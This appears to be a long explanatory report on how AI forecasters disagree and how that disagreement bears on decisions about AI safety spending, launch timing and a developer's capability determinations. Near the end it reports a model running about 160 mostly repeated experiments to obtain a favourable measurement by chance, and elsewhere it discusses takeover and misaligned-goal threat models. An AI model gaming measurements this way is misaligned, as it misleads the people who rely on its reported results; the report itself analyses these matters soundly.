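| Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
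| Wealth share of the richest tenth, 2030 | 80.1% | 13.8% | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| Wealth share of the richest tenth, 2050 | 79.0% | 19.0% | 1.8% | 0.1% |

Most of the economists' disagreement is about what would happen at a given level of AI (the second column of figures), rather than about the pace of AI (the last column). For growth in 2030, disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI is more than fifty times as large as disagreement about which level will arrive. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts differ mainly over the economic effects of capable AI. Cunningham had argued the reverse in 2025, saying that people who disagree about AI's economic impact disagree "about the AI, not about the economics".

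The last column is small partly because these economists think the pace of AI progress has little effect on growth. The pooled standard deviation for growth in 2030 is 1.49 points, so the total variance is about 2.2. If the rapid scenario has a probability of 14% and raises expected growth by about one point, the difference between scenarios contributes only 0.14 × 0.86 × 1², or 0.12, about 5% of the total. The same disagreement about pace would contribute far more in a group that expected rapid AI to multiply growth tenfold. Karger and colleagues accept that their sample may not include the people with the most extreme views.

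The method also treats some disagreement about pace as disagreement about effects. Respondents gave full ranges only for the rapid scenario and for their overall forecast, so the analysis merges the slow and moderate scenarios. Economists disagreed most about the slow scenario. The middle half gave it probabilities from 17% to 60%, compared with 7% to 20% for the rapid one. This probably makes little difference for growth in 2030. Growth differs by 0.6 points between the two merged scenarios, so if probabilities for the slow one have a standard deviation of about 30 points, the misclassified variance is roughly (0.3 × 0.6)², or 0.03. That is between 1% and 2% of the total variance, still far below 16.1%.

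The figures for 2050 are harder to interpret because the scenarios specify what AI can do in 2030 but leave the following twenty years open. Two economists who agree about 2030 could expect very different AI in 2050, and the method would count that as disagreement about AI's effects. This may partly explain why disagreement within scenarios reaches 39.7% for the labour force in 2050.

Karger and colleagues raise a similar problem. Each scenario combines thinking, programming and robotics, so respondents may have imagined different mixtures. The researchers think the effect was small, because most of the written explanations that departed from the scenario descriptions did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking than in robotics. They also had to remove between 11% and 21% of the economists' distributions, depending on the question, because the conditional and overall forecasts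 were inconsistent with each other.

For growth in 2030, each economist's own uncertainty makes up 84% of the variance, compared with 49% in the expert panel. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. The survey showed growth's long history next to each question, which may have drawn the estimates together, while AI-discovered drugs have no such history. There is therefore no general figure for how much AI forecasters disagree, and a developer can't use a figure from a survey on another subject.

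When the expert panel answered similar questions in February 2026, it gave the rapid scenario higher probabilities than the survey's respondents had, but its economic forecasts were much the same. This is further evidence that, in these groups, beliefs about pace have little influence on beliefs about the economy.

### Eight weeks of argument

The widest gap on record between two carefully questioned groups comes from an experiment in April and May 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs the expert panel, brought together 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven of them, including nine superforecasters, were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The other eleven were specialists who were worried that it would. The organisers found these specialists through the effective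 altruism community and Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

The sceptics and the worried participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median probability of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The worried group's estimate therefore went from 250 times the sceptics' to about 170 times. Many participants said the arguments they had heard were not what changed their forecasts.

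The two groups disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond human abilities, whether it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Both thought it about 90% likely that, by 2100, AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important mental work. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap between them, because each side could summarise the other's case well. Learning the answer to the best question they could find that would be settled by 2030 would close only about 5% of the gap on average.

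The two sides were much closer over a longer period and a wider range of disasters. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. The worried group expected that in 2045 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

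The organisers recruited people because they disagreed, so the experiment can't show how common such gaps are. It is better evidence of how long the gaps last among people trying to resolve them. *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2025, but the forecasts date from spring 2023. The sceptics generally said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would change their minds, so their forecast may no longer be 0.12%.

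### Disagreement in the tails

A larger group with less extreme opinions can still disagree about extreme outcomes. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own.

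For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years. The middle level, "substantial", meant up to 99 casualties or $1 million to $100 million in losses. The highest, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If no new precautions were taken, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, including 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities.

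Saeri and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about severity was largest over the probability of catastrophe, while their average harm scores clustered around "substantial". The experts disagreed more about dangerous capabilities, AI systems with the wrong goals and the concentration of power than about risks with past cases to count, such as cybercrime.

Forecasters who agree on the average can still differ widely in expected loss if most of that loss comes from the tail. In an invented example, two experts answer on the five-level scale. The first gives 5% to the lowest level, 90% to the middle and 5% to the highest. The second gives 25%, 50% and 25%. Both have an average score of 3. If the loss is 1 at the lowest level and rises tenfold with each level, to 10,000 at the highest, the first expert's expected loss is about 590 and the second's is about 2,550. Yet their disagreement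 would be zero if it were measured by applying the law of total variance to their scores, because that method compares only the forecasters' means.

The Delphi averages warrant some caution because experts rated only the risks they knew about, which may be the ones that worry them most, and some had volunteered to take part. Each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings.

### Different questions and different values

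Some apparent disagreements arise because forecasters answer different questions. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about the use of AI in schools after finding that panellists had read it in opposite ways. Saeri and colleagues described one scenario as "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce risks and deliberately left out the details, so one expert may have imagined a few voluntary standards and another a strict licensing regime. The same study's definition of catastrophe also covers harms as different as a million deaths and the worldwide collapse of democracy.

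Differing definitions also complicate comparisons between studies. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced probabilities of AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, far below the Delphi averages. But one of those tournaments counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed about 800 million people. That definition certainly explains some of the gap, though real disagreement may also contribute.

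Agreement can be just as misleading. In the panel's fourth round, experts expected the world's largest data centres to have a total capacity of 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030 and superforecasters expected 86, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute found that forecasters who gave similar answers in that round disagreed deeply about the reasons. Some attributed the building boom and high company valuations to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in far more revenue. These two groups would probably react in opposite ways to a fall in share prices, so their agreement may not last.

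Other disputes are about what people want. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists and the public made similar forecasts of annual growth to 2030, at 2.5% and 2.4%. But 57% of the public supported a government guarantee of a job for every adult, compared with 14% of the economists, even though the economists expected this policy to increase labour force participation more than any of the other five policies in the survey. Far more of the economists supported retraining for displaced workers (72%) and more generous unemployment insurance (62%), although their median forecast was that the insurance would affect neither growth nor participation. Their preferences must rest on values, or on costs and benefits that the survey didn't ask them to forecast.

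For the largest risks, values seem to matter less. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to extract arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast and classify each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value. In the debate over existential risk, the two sides differed mainly about forecasts and causes. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, agree that human extinction would be unacceptable and that AI has certain abilities today, but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

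Definitions and values played a larger part in the debate over AI companions. One guest cited measured reductions in loneliness. Another accepted the measurements but denied that comfort from an artificial partner is the good people should measure, so more data about loneliness would not settle their disagreement.

The same study found that many opposing conclusions don't contradict each other. For example, someone can believe both that AI will create valuable new work and that it will ruin some existing careers. When the models paired an optimistic conclusion with a pessimistic one, the two were incompatible in 82% of cases for existential risk, 37% for jobs and 26% for human relationships. These results describe what podcast guests said, as interpreted by language models, and human coders checked the extracted arguments for only thirty speakers. The results do agree with the adversarial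 collaboration, where the main differences were also about what powerful AI would do.

### Disagreements that can change a choice

Even a real disagreement about facts affects a decision only if the forecasts fall on opposite sides of a switching probability, and the share of variance due to disagreement is a poor guide to whether they do. Forecasts of 4% and 6% fall on opposite sides of the developer's 5% switching probability, although disagreement accounts for only 0.2% of their pooled variance. Forecasters at 45% and 99% would both hold the model back, even though the share is 36%. A share like the panel's 51% shows that a choice might depend on who was asked, but the switching probability is also needed to find out whether it does.

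The same set of forecasts can be divided for one decision and united for another. A quarter of the economists gave rapid AI progress a probability of 6.7% or less, the median was 10%, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. Suppose a government is considering a retraining fund that would be worth its cost only if progress turned out to be rapid. If the fund's switching probability is 10%, the economists divide down the middle. If it is 30%, at least three quarters of them would advise against the fund, and it makes no difference to them whether the true probability is 5% or 20%. (The fund and its switching probabilities are invented, but the quartiles are real.)

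After eight weeks of the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic's forecast had risen from 0.10% to 0.12% and the median worried participant's had fallen from 25% to 20%. These shifts would have changed only choices with a switching probability inside one of those two ranges. The two forecasters would still disagree on any choice that switches between 0.12% and 20%, including many choices about how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe. Their near-agreement about the next thousand years doesn't help much with decisions about what to do before 2045.

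All of this assumes that the forecasters share a loss table and differ only over probabilities, as in the developer's example. The economic survey suggests that this assumption can miss most of the disagreement. If a government's loss table has "rapid progress" and "no rapid progress" as its states, the economists differ mainly about how bad each state would be, and combining their scenario probabilities with a single loss table would make them look more united than they are. The government could instead define its states by the outcomes it cares about, such as whether fewer than half of adults are in the labour force in 2050. Each economist's probability for that outcome would then reflect both how fast they expect AI to advance and what effects they expect it to have.

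## AI spending and timing decisions, forecaster by forecaster

The switching probability for a spending decision is easy to work out. Suppose a safety measure costs c and cuts the probability p of a catastrophe by a fraction r, and the catastrophe would cause a loss of V. The measure saves p × r × V on average, so it is worth taking when

p × r × V > c, or p > c / (r × V).

This illustration uses invented programmes. Let V, the loss if all 330 million people in the US died, be $3,300 trillion. This values each life at $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use when they assess safety rules. Let r be 1%. The low forecast is the sceptics' final median in the adversarial collaboration, the middle forecast is the median answer of the 1,321 AI researchers, and the high forecast is the final median of the worried participants in the collaboration.

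| Forecast | Break-even cost | $20 billion programme | $400 billion programme | $2 trillion programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | $40 billion | Take | Reject | Reject |
| 5% | $1.65 trillion | Take | Take | Reject |
| 20% | $6.6 trillion | Take | Take | Take |

The programmes' switching probabilities, above which each is worth funding, are 0.06%, 1.2% and 6.1%. Sceptics, at 0.12%, and worried forecasters, at 20%, can both support the $20 billion programme without resolving their disagreement, because both estimates exceed its 0.06% threshold. For the $2 trillion programme, with its 6.1% threshold, the decision also depends on how the two estimates are pooled. The linear pool is about 10%, which favours the programme, while the geometric pool is 1.7%, which doesn't.

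The calculation ignores discounting, although the spending happens now and the deaths may be decades away. It leaves out everyone outside the US, which makes V too small, and any benefits people lose if the measure delays useful AI, which makes c too small. The $10 million figure comes from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk, and it may not apply to the death of everyone in a country.

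The value of r is also a guess, and forecasters probably disagree about it. Suppose the sceptic thinks a catastrophe would be easy to prevent and puts r at 10%, while the worried forecaster thinks it would be very hard and puts r at 0.1%. Their break-even costs are then about $400 billion and $660 billion, which differ by less than a factor of two even though their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 170. A government that asked these forecasters only for p would not learn that they roughly agree about the budget.

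Economists and philosophers have published more detailed models of these choices. Some of the results below come from putting individual forecasts into those models' equations.

### How much to spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, builds the break-even reasoning into an economic model. A typical American divides each year's income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. After ten years, the catastrophe either kills everyone or never happens. If a share s of income goes on prevention, the remaining risk is

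(1 − φ)δ + φδe^(−as).

Here δ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and a measures how effective the money is. The baseline sets φ at a half and assumes that spending one whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, which makes a about 6.9. Spending should rise until the last dollar would do as much good if people consumed it instead. With the baseline values, that happens when

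e^(6.9s) = 423 × δ × (1 − s)².

The 423 is the product of a, φ and the value of the person's remaining life, which is about 122 years of consumption after discounting. If 423 × δ is below 1, no positive s solves the equation, so it is best to spend nothing. The switching probability is therefore 1/423, or 0.24%.

| Risk if nobody spends anything | Best share of GDP to spend each year | Where the figure comes from |
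|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 0% | Calculated from the equation |
| 0.5% | 8.3% | Jones |
| 1% | 15.8% | Jones |
| 2% | 23.2% | Jones |
| 5% | 33% | Calculated from the equation |
| 20% | 46% | Calculated from the equation |

The calculated rows are only illustrative, because the forecasts of 0.12% and 20% cover the period to 2100, while the model assumes all the risk falls within ten years. The 5% and 20% rows also exceed the highest risk in Jones's main results, which is 2%. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in 2020 in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, though Jones doesn't claim this was the right amount.

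Once the risk passes the switching probability, the best budget rises quickly at first and then flattens out. The best budgets for forecasters at 0.12% and 1% differ by 16 percentage points of GDP, while those for forecasters at 5% and 20% differ by 13. Someone choosing a budget would gain more from learning whether the risk is above or below a few tenths of a percent than whether it is 5% or 20%.

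The average of the forecasters' budgets differs from the budget chosen for their average forecast. The forecasts of 0.12% and 20% lead to budgets of 0% and 46%, which average 23%, while the average forecast (the linear pool) leads to a budget of about 40%. A planner who thinks the two forecasters are equally likely to be right should spend about 40%, because expected welfare in this model is linear in δ.

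In a simulation in the paper, Jones drew 10 million combinations of inputs, with δ between 0% and 2%, and found the best budget for each. These budgets averaged 8.1% of GDP, and for a third of the combinations the best budget was zero. The 8.1% figure is the average choice of 10 million planners who each know their own inputs. A single planner who is unsure of the inputs has to average the benefits before choosing, and will generally choose a different budget.

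How effectively the money reduces risk can matter more than the forecast. If spending a year's GDP would remove only 1% of the removable risk, the switching probability rises from 0.24% to about 16%. If it would remove 99%, and all of the risk is removable, the switching probability falls to about 0.02%, and even the forecaster who gives 0.12% should spend about 4% of GDP a year. Both cases lie within the ranges Jones tried, and their switching probabilities differ by a factor of about 900, far more than the two median forecasts do.

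The value of life and the risk enter the equation in the same way, so halving either one cuts the baseline budget to 8.3%. Counting one future generation as large as the present population raises the baseline budget to 29.5%.

### How long to accept a risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asked when people should stop using an AI that makes them richer but could kill them all. Each year they use it, the AI raises consumption by 10%, five times the usual US growth rate, and has a probability δ of ending the world. If they stop, they keep the living standard they have reached.

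One more year is worth the risk as long as

δ × v < 10%,

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the US v is about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a person consumes around $40,000. So people should stop at once if δ is at least 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year. If δ is lower, they should carry on until they are so rich that v reaches 10%/δ. How soon that happens depends on γ, a measure of risk aversion. With a high γ, people who are already well off gain little from more consumption, so v rises quickly.

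The table gives the best number of years to run the AI, with the total risk over those years in brackets. The results for 0.5% come from applying the paper's formula to a lower risk.

| Risk aversion | δ = 0.5% a year | δ = 1% a year | δ = 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 140 years (50%) | 40 years (33%) | Stop at once |
| γ = 2 | 11 years (5%) | 4.5 years (4%) | Stop at once |
| γ = 3 | 6 years (3%) | 2.4 years (2%) | Stop at once |

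A small disagreement about risk can reverse a decision in Jones's example, though Jones calls its 1% and 2% risks "completely made up". With risk aversion of γ = 1, a forecaster who puts the risk at 1% would run the AI for 40 years, while one who puts it at 2% wouldn't start. Risk aversion doesn't affect whether to start, but it greatly affects how long to continue. Two forecasters who both put the risk at 1% would stop 35 years apart if one has γ = 1 and the other γ = 2.

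It's also odd that people accept a higher total risk under the lower forecast. Each year looks safer, so they accept many more years of risk.

The model uses a risk per year, but many panels give only a total. A 20% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 2.2% a year, and at that rate the model implies that people should stop at once. Spread over 75 years, it is about 0.3% a year, and they should carry on. Two experts who agree on 20% by 2100 could therefore favour opposite policies if one expects a brief dangerous period and the other expects a long one. At the forecast of 0.12%, people should carry on even if all of the risk falls in a single year.

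The caution in the lower rows has one large exception. Jones finds that if AI also cuts death rates, even risk-averse people can accept large risks, because the gain and the loss are then both measured in years of life.

### When to launch

Bostrom (2026) starts from that exception in the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He asks when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, if only the interests of people alive today count. Bostrom assumes that these people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. A successful launch would hold their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years on average, while a failed launch would kill everyone.

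If the only options are to launch now or never, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, which is true when p is below 97%. If a successful launch would extend life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, p would have to be below 33%.

Waiting can be better than either option, because safety work reduces p over time. But people keep dying in the meantime. Let k be the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk, and let m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400 be the annual death rates before and after a successful launch. The wait that maximises life expectancy is

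t = (1/k) × ln[p(m₀ + k) / (m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. The switching probability between launching and waiting is therefore (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k). This is 18.6% if safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year and 3.4% if it cuts the risk by half each year. Bostrom reports these waits:

| Annual cut in the risk | p = 1% | p = 5% | p = 20% | p = 50% | p = 80% |
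|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | None | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

If the risk falls by 10% a year, the forecaster who puts it at 0.12% would launch at once, and the forecaster who puts it at 20% would wait eight months. Under the 20% forecast, the wait would add less than one year to a life expectancy of 1,120 years.

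Disagreements at higher risks have larger consequences. Suppose one forecaster says 1% and another says 50%, and the risk falls by 10% a year. Waiting 9.4 years adds about 210 years to life expectancy under the 50% forecast and subtracts about 274 under the 1% forecast. The linear pool, 25.5%, implies a wait of three years, which neither forecaster would choose. The three-year wait gives 93 fewer years of life expectancy than the best option under the 1% forecast, and 82 fewer than the best option under the 50% forecast. Like the developer's safeguards, the three-year wait is a reasonable hedge for someone who weights the two forecasters equally.

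People who agree on every forecast can still want very different launch dates. In Bostrom's basic model, if the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, it is best to launch at once. With the same risk, if people discount future years of life by 3% a year, the best wait is 29.1 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life before it, it is again best to launch at once. If each additional year of life is also worth less than the one before, the best wait is 4.4 years.

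Counting future generations, which the paper leaves for later work, could change the answer even more. A rough extension that isn't in the paper values them at w times the value of today's people's lives after a successful launch. If only a failed launch threatens them, the switching probability becomes (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + (1 + w)k). With the risk falling by 10% a year, it drops from 18.6% to 10.3% for w = 1 and to 0.23% for w = 100. Much of the case for launching soon therefore depends on whose interests count.

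Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

The assumption that risk falls at a constant rate is also doubtful. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after a launchable system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. In one version of the model, this work cuts the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, and 5% a year for five years after that. The best wait is then 1.3 years for both a forecaster who puts the initial risk at 20% and one who puts it at 50%, because both would stop waiting when progress slows to 5% a year. Forecasters who disagree about the risk can therefore choose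 the same wait if they agree about when safety work will slow down.

### When to spend the money

Funders of AI safety research have to decide how fast to spend. Money spent now buys research that will be ready if advanced AI comes soon, while saved money grows and can pay for more research later. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this choice for the funders then supporting safety work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

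The model maximises

∫ Q(t) p(t) e^(−dt) dt.

Here p(t) is the forecaster's distribution over the date when AGI arrives, and Q(t) is the probability that things go well if it arrives at time t. Q(t) depends on how much research and how much influence over AI developers the funders have bought by then. The discount rate d, set at 2% a year, accounts for other disasters that might make the work useless.

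These are the approximate shares of their capital that the funders should have spent each year up to 2030:

| Median arrival date | Safety is easy | Safety is moderately hard | Safety is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

Funders were spending at most 3%. Under this model, the recommended rate was higher in all nine combinations, so funders could have decided to spend faster without agreeing on a date. How much faster depended on the date, especially if safety was hard.

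If safety was hard, a funder who expected AGI in 2030 should have spent more, but one who expected it in 2050 should have spent less. This is probably because Q follows an S-shaped curve, on which a little research achieves almost nothing and the largest gains come in the middle. When the problem is hard and there is time, a funder does better to let the money grow until it can buy enough research to reach the middle. Finding this pattern requires asking forecasters about both the date and the difficulty.

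The 2022 figures are now mainly of historical interest. The model assumed that the funders' capital grew by 20% a year, and the estimate of that capital drew on the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed the following month. The model's roughly 40 inputs came with a warning that each estimate rested on "at least five minutes" of thought, "sometimes no more". In the online discussion of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a reader was surprised that the heaviest spending always began after AGI's most likely arrival date, and asked whether this counted against the model.

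The choice of model can matter as much as the forecast. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* studies the same trade-off with different assumptions and finds a best spending rate of no more than 5% a year, even with an early arrival date. A funder who expects AI to arrive early could therefore spend 5% or 35% a year, depending on which model they trusted. That gap is as wide as the one between the rates for the 2050 and 2030 forecasts in the "hard" column.

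### When a safeguard has to be ready

A safeguard that arrives after the capability it is meant to control has missed part of its purpose, and one that arrives decades too soon may need years of upkeep. Take the two forecasters from the discussion of averaging dates, one of whom expects a capability around 2030 and the other around 2060. The median of their linear pool is 2045. Suppose each year the safeguard is late costs 10, and each year it is early costs 1. (These costs are invented, and the table treats both dates as exact.)

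| Safeguard ready in | Loss if the capability arrives in 2030 | Loss if it arrives in 2060 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| 2045 | 150 | 15 | 82.5 |
| 2060 | 300 | 0 | 150 |

The plan based on the pooled median is 15 years late under one forecast and 15 years early under the other. Its average loss is more than five times that of planning for the earlier date.

The fault lies in using the median, and a different point on the same pooled distribution gives a good plan. Let F be the probability that the capability has arrived by the deadline. Moving the deadline back by a year adds a year of lateness with probability F, and saves a year of upkeep with probability 1 − F. If lateness costs l a year and upkeep costs e, the two effects balance when

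F × l = (1 − F) × e, which gives F = e / (e + l).

Here that is 1/11, or about 9%, so the safeguard should be ready by the date by which the planner sees a 9% chance that the capability will have arrived. That date is about 2028 for the first forecaster alone, about 2058 for the second, and between 2028 and 2029 for the linear pool. The median would be the right date only if being late and being early were equally bad.

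Planning for the early date protects the developer if the first forecast is right, but the developer pays for 30 years of upkeep if the second is right. A staged plan can avoid most of that cost. Suppose the developer prepares everything except a final stage that takes three years, and keeping the unfinished safeguard ready costs 0.1 a year. The developer starts the final stage when it sees a sign that the capability is coming.

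If the sign appears three years ahead, the safeguard is on time under both forecasts and the average loss is 1.5. With two years' warning, the safeguard is a year late and the average loss is 11.5, which still beats the 15 from finishing everything by 2030. With one year's warning, the average loss is 21.5, and the developer would have done better to finish early. The staged plan therefore works only if the warning is nearly as long as the final stage, and if the developer can pause cheaply and recognise the sign. (Timeline forecasts often rely on the same model of AI progress, so a sign taken from that model may fail under both.)

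Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend that governments plan this way. They suggest choosing in advance the signs that would lead planners to reconsider, such as AI systems finishing weeks-long software projects without help or automating more than half of AI research. They also suggest preparing for several possible dates, as defence planners prepare for several possible wars.

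Warnings and tests have some value in the published models, but the amount varies a lot. Cook and Corlouer added an alarm six months before AGI arrives, when funders could spend a tenth of their remaining money. This raised the value of the best plan by 36%. An alarm a year ahead, with a fifth of the money available, raised it by 56%. The best plan also spent faster before the alarm than it would have if no alarm were possible.

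Bostrom modelled a decision about when to launch an AI whose initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Periodic safety tests let the decision-maker choose the launch date based on the results, instead of picking one date for all seven risks. In one scenario with tests, the average wait is 1.4 years when the initial risk is 1% and 8.9 years when it is 99%. The tests increased expected value by only 3.6% in that scenario and by less than 0.1% in another, partly because the model assumes that they are infrequent and not very sensitive.

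Some work has to start before there are clear signs of when AGI will arrive. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of building up AI safety research in China, which looks more valuable if AGI is far off but would probably take a long time. A forecaster who expects AGI late may therefore have as much reason to start that work now as one who expects it early has to prepare plans based on today's techniques.

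## A developer's risk determination based on individual staff judgements

In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, used a survey of its own staff to help decide whether a new model had reached a dangerous level of capability. It published how many people gave each answer and what happened when it followed up with some respondents. Anthropic didn't work out what the decision would have been under each respondent's view, but readers can do so from its figures. This is a rare real example of the kind of decision invented above.

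AI could take over the research that produces better AI, and progress could then become too fast for anyone to assess the risks. Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, at the time set the threshold for this risk at the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for the company. Once a model crossed it, the company needed a specified level of security and an "affirmative case", a document that identifies the main risks from a model with the wrong goals and explains how the company has reduced them to an acceptable level.

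### From seven respondents to sixteen

Anthropic surveyed staff about their use of new models at least as early as Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety document for a model released later that year, includes a similar survey. According to a passage quoted from it online, none of seven researchers believed the model could completely automate the work of a junior machine-learning researcher. One estimated that the model increased their productivity by about 100%, and five others gave figures between 15% and 40%.

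Seven people is a small sample. Even if a third of the company's researchers had believed the model could do the job, seven chosen at random would all have said no about 6% of the time. At that stage, though, the survey was only one of several pieces of evidence.

By February 2026, staff judgements had become the main basis for the determination. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the model had passed most of the automated tests that used to show when a model was safely below the threshold. In one test, the model sped up a piece of code 427-fold when run with experimental software around the model. Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take a human expert about 40 hours.

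Anthropic therefore asked 16 members of its technical staff about their own areas of work. The question was whether the model could, with a probability above 50%, replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to its tools and supporting software. Their first answers were:

- unlikely within three months: 11
- likely with such improvements: 3
- already possible: 2

Anthropic then contacted the five people who hadn't said "unlikely". Several of them had given other answers that seemed to contradict this one, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help, or reporting that it had barely sped up their own work. Anthropic reports that all five either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more doubtful on reflection. It summarized the survey as showing that 0 of 16 participants believed the model could become such a replacement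 within three months.

Anthropic said the case for ruling out the capability was more tenuous than for any previous model, and that the model was in a "gray zone". It had not set a pass mark for the survey in advance, but it expected a model over the threshold to get many positive answers across most or all parts of the company.

### METR's review

Anthropic relied on the same survey in a risk report that month, where it argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, accepts that conclusion in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), but finds that the report's evidence doesn't establish it. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations, and kept the right to veto publication, but asked for no redactions.

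Anthropic told the reviewers that one of the five people never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up, and "was clearly answering something different". METR objected that the published summary counted a missing answer as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that 15 participants put the probability below 50% and one didn't directly answer. METR dropped the objection from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

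The answer scale was a larger problem. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the capability almost impossible and someone who gave it a 45% chance both had to choose it. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

Another objection is that Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR thought employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It saw no sign of strong pressure in this case, but it had only summaries to judge from. The survey's wording also favoured ruling the capability out. The opening described the survey as a main input on "ruling out or in" the next level of safeguards, and the table containing the crucial question covered capabilities of an entry-level researcher "that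 we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

METR rated the coarse scale as a significant issue, and the follow-up, the wording and the small sample as minor ones. It was also sceptical that staff could judge how much a model they had hardly used might improve with better tools.

Its broadest criticism would apply even to a perfect survey, because AI might speed up progress enormously without being able to replace a researcher completely. For example, AI could run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people still chose the direction of the research. Even if every respondent correctly answered that complete replacement was "unlikely", their answers would not rule out the danger of such a speed-up.

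METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence from outside the survey. Its own tests supported the conclusion, and the public had used Claude Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a risky field of research. METR would probably have disagreed based on the original risk report alone. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi similarly concluded that Anthropic had chosen the right level of safeguards for the model's release, but that its system for choosing them had stopped working.

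### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model available only to selected partners. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports a survey of 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its supporting software. Anthropic did not follow up with the respondents, but suspected that these numbers would have fallen if it had, as they did after follow-up for the previous model.

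By then, a new version of the policy had changed the threshold. A model now crosses it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. So someone could think Mythos Preview was already as good as an entry-level researcher without thinking it had crossed the threshold.

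The share of respondents who gave worrying answers hardly changed between the two surveys, from 5 in 16 to 5 in 18, although the second model was far more capable. The questions and the people differed, and results from such small groups vary a lot by chance. Still, a measure that barely changes when capability increases this much can't be much use for warning of risk.

Anthropic no longer relied mainly on the survey. It decided that the model was below the threshold mainly because staff had used it extensively and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of applying the policy, made this qualitative judgement based on conversations with employees and observation of their work. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

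The company published some examples to support its determination. In one, the model wrote a technical tutorial in which the user found four factual errors, some after asking the model to check its facts. In another, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, to get a favorable measurement by chance. Outsiders can assess failures like these more easily than a count of staff opinions.

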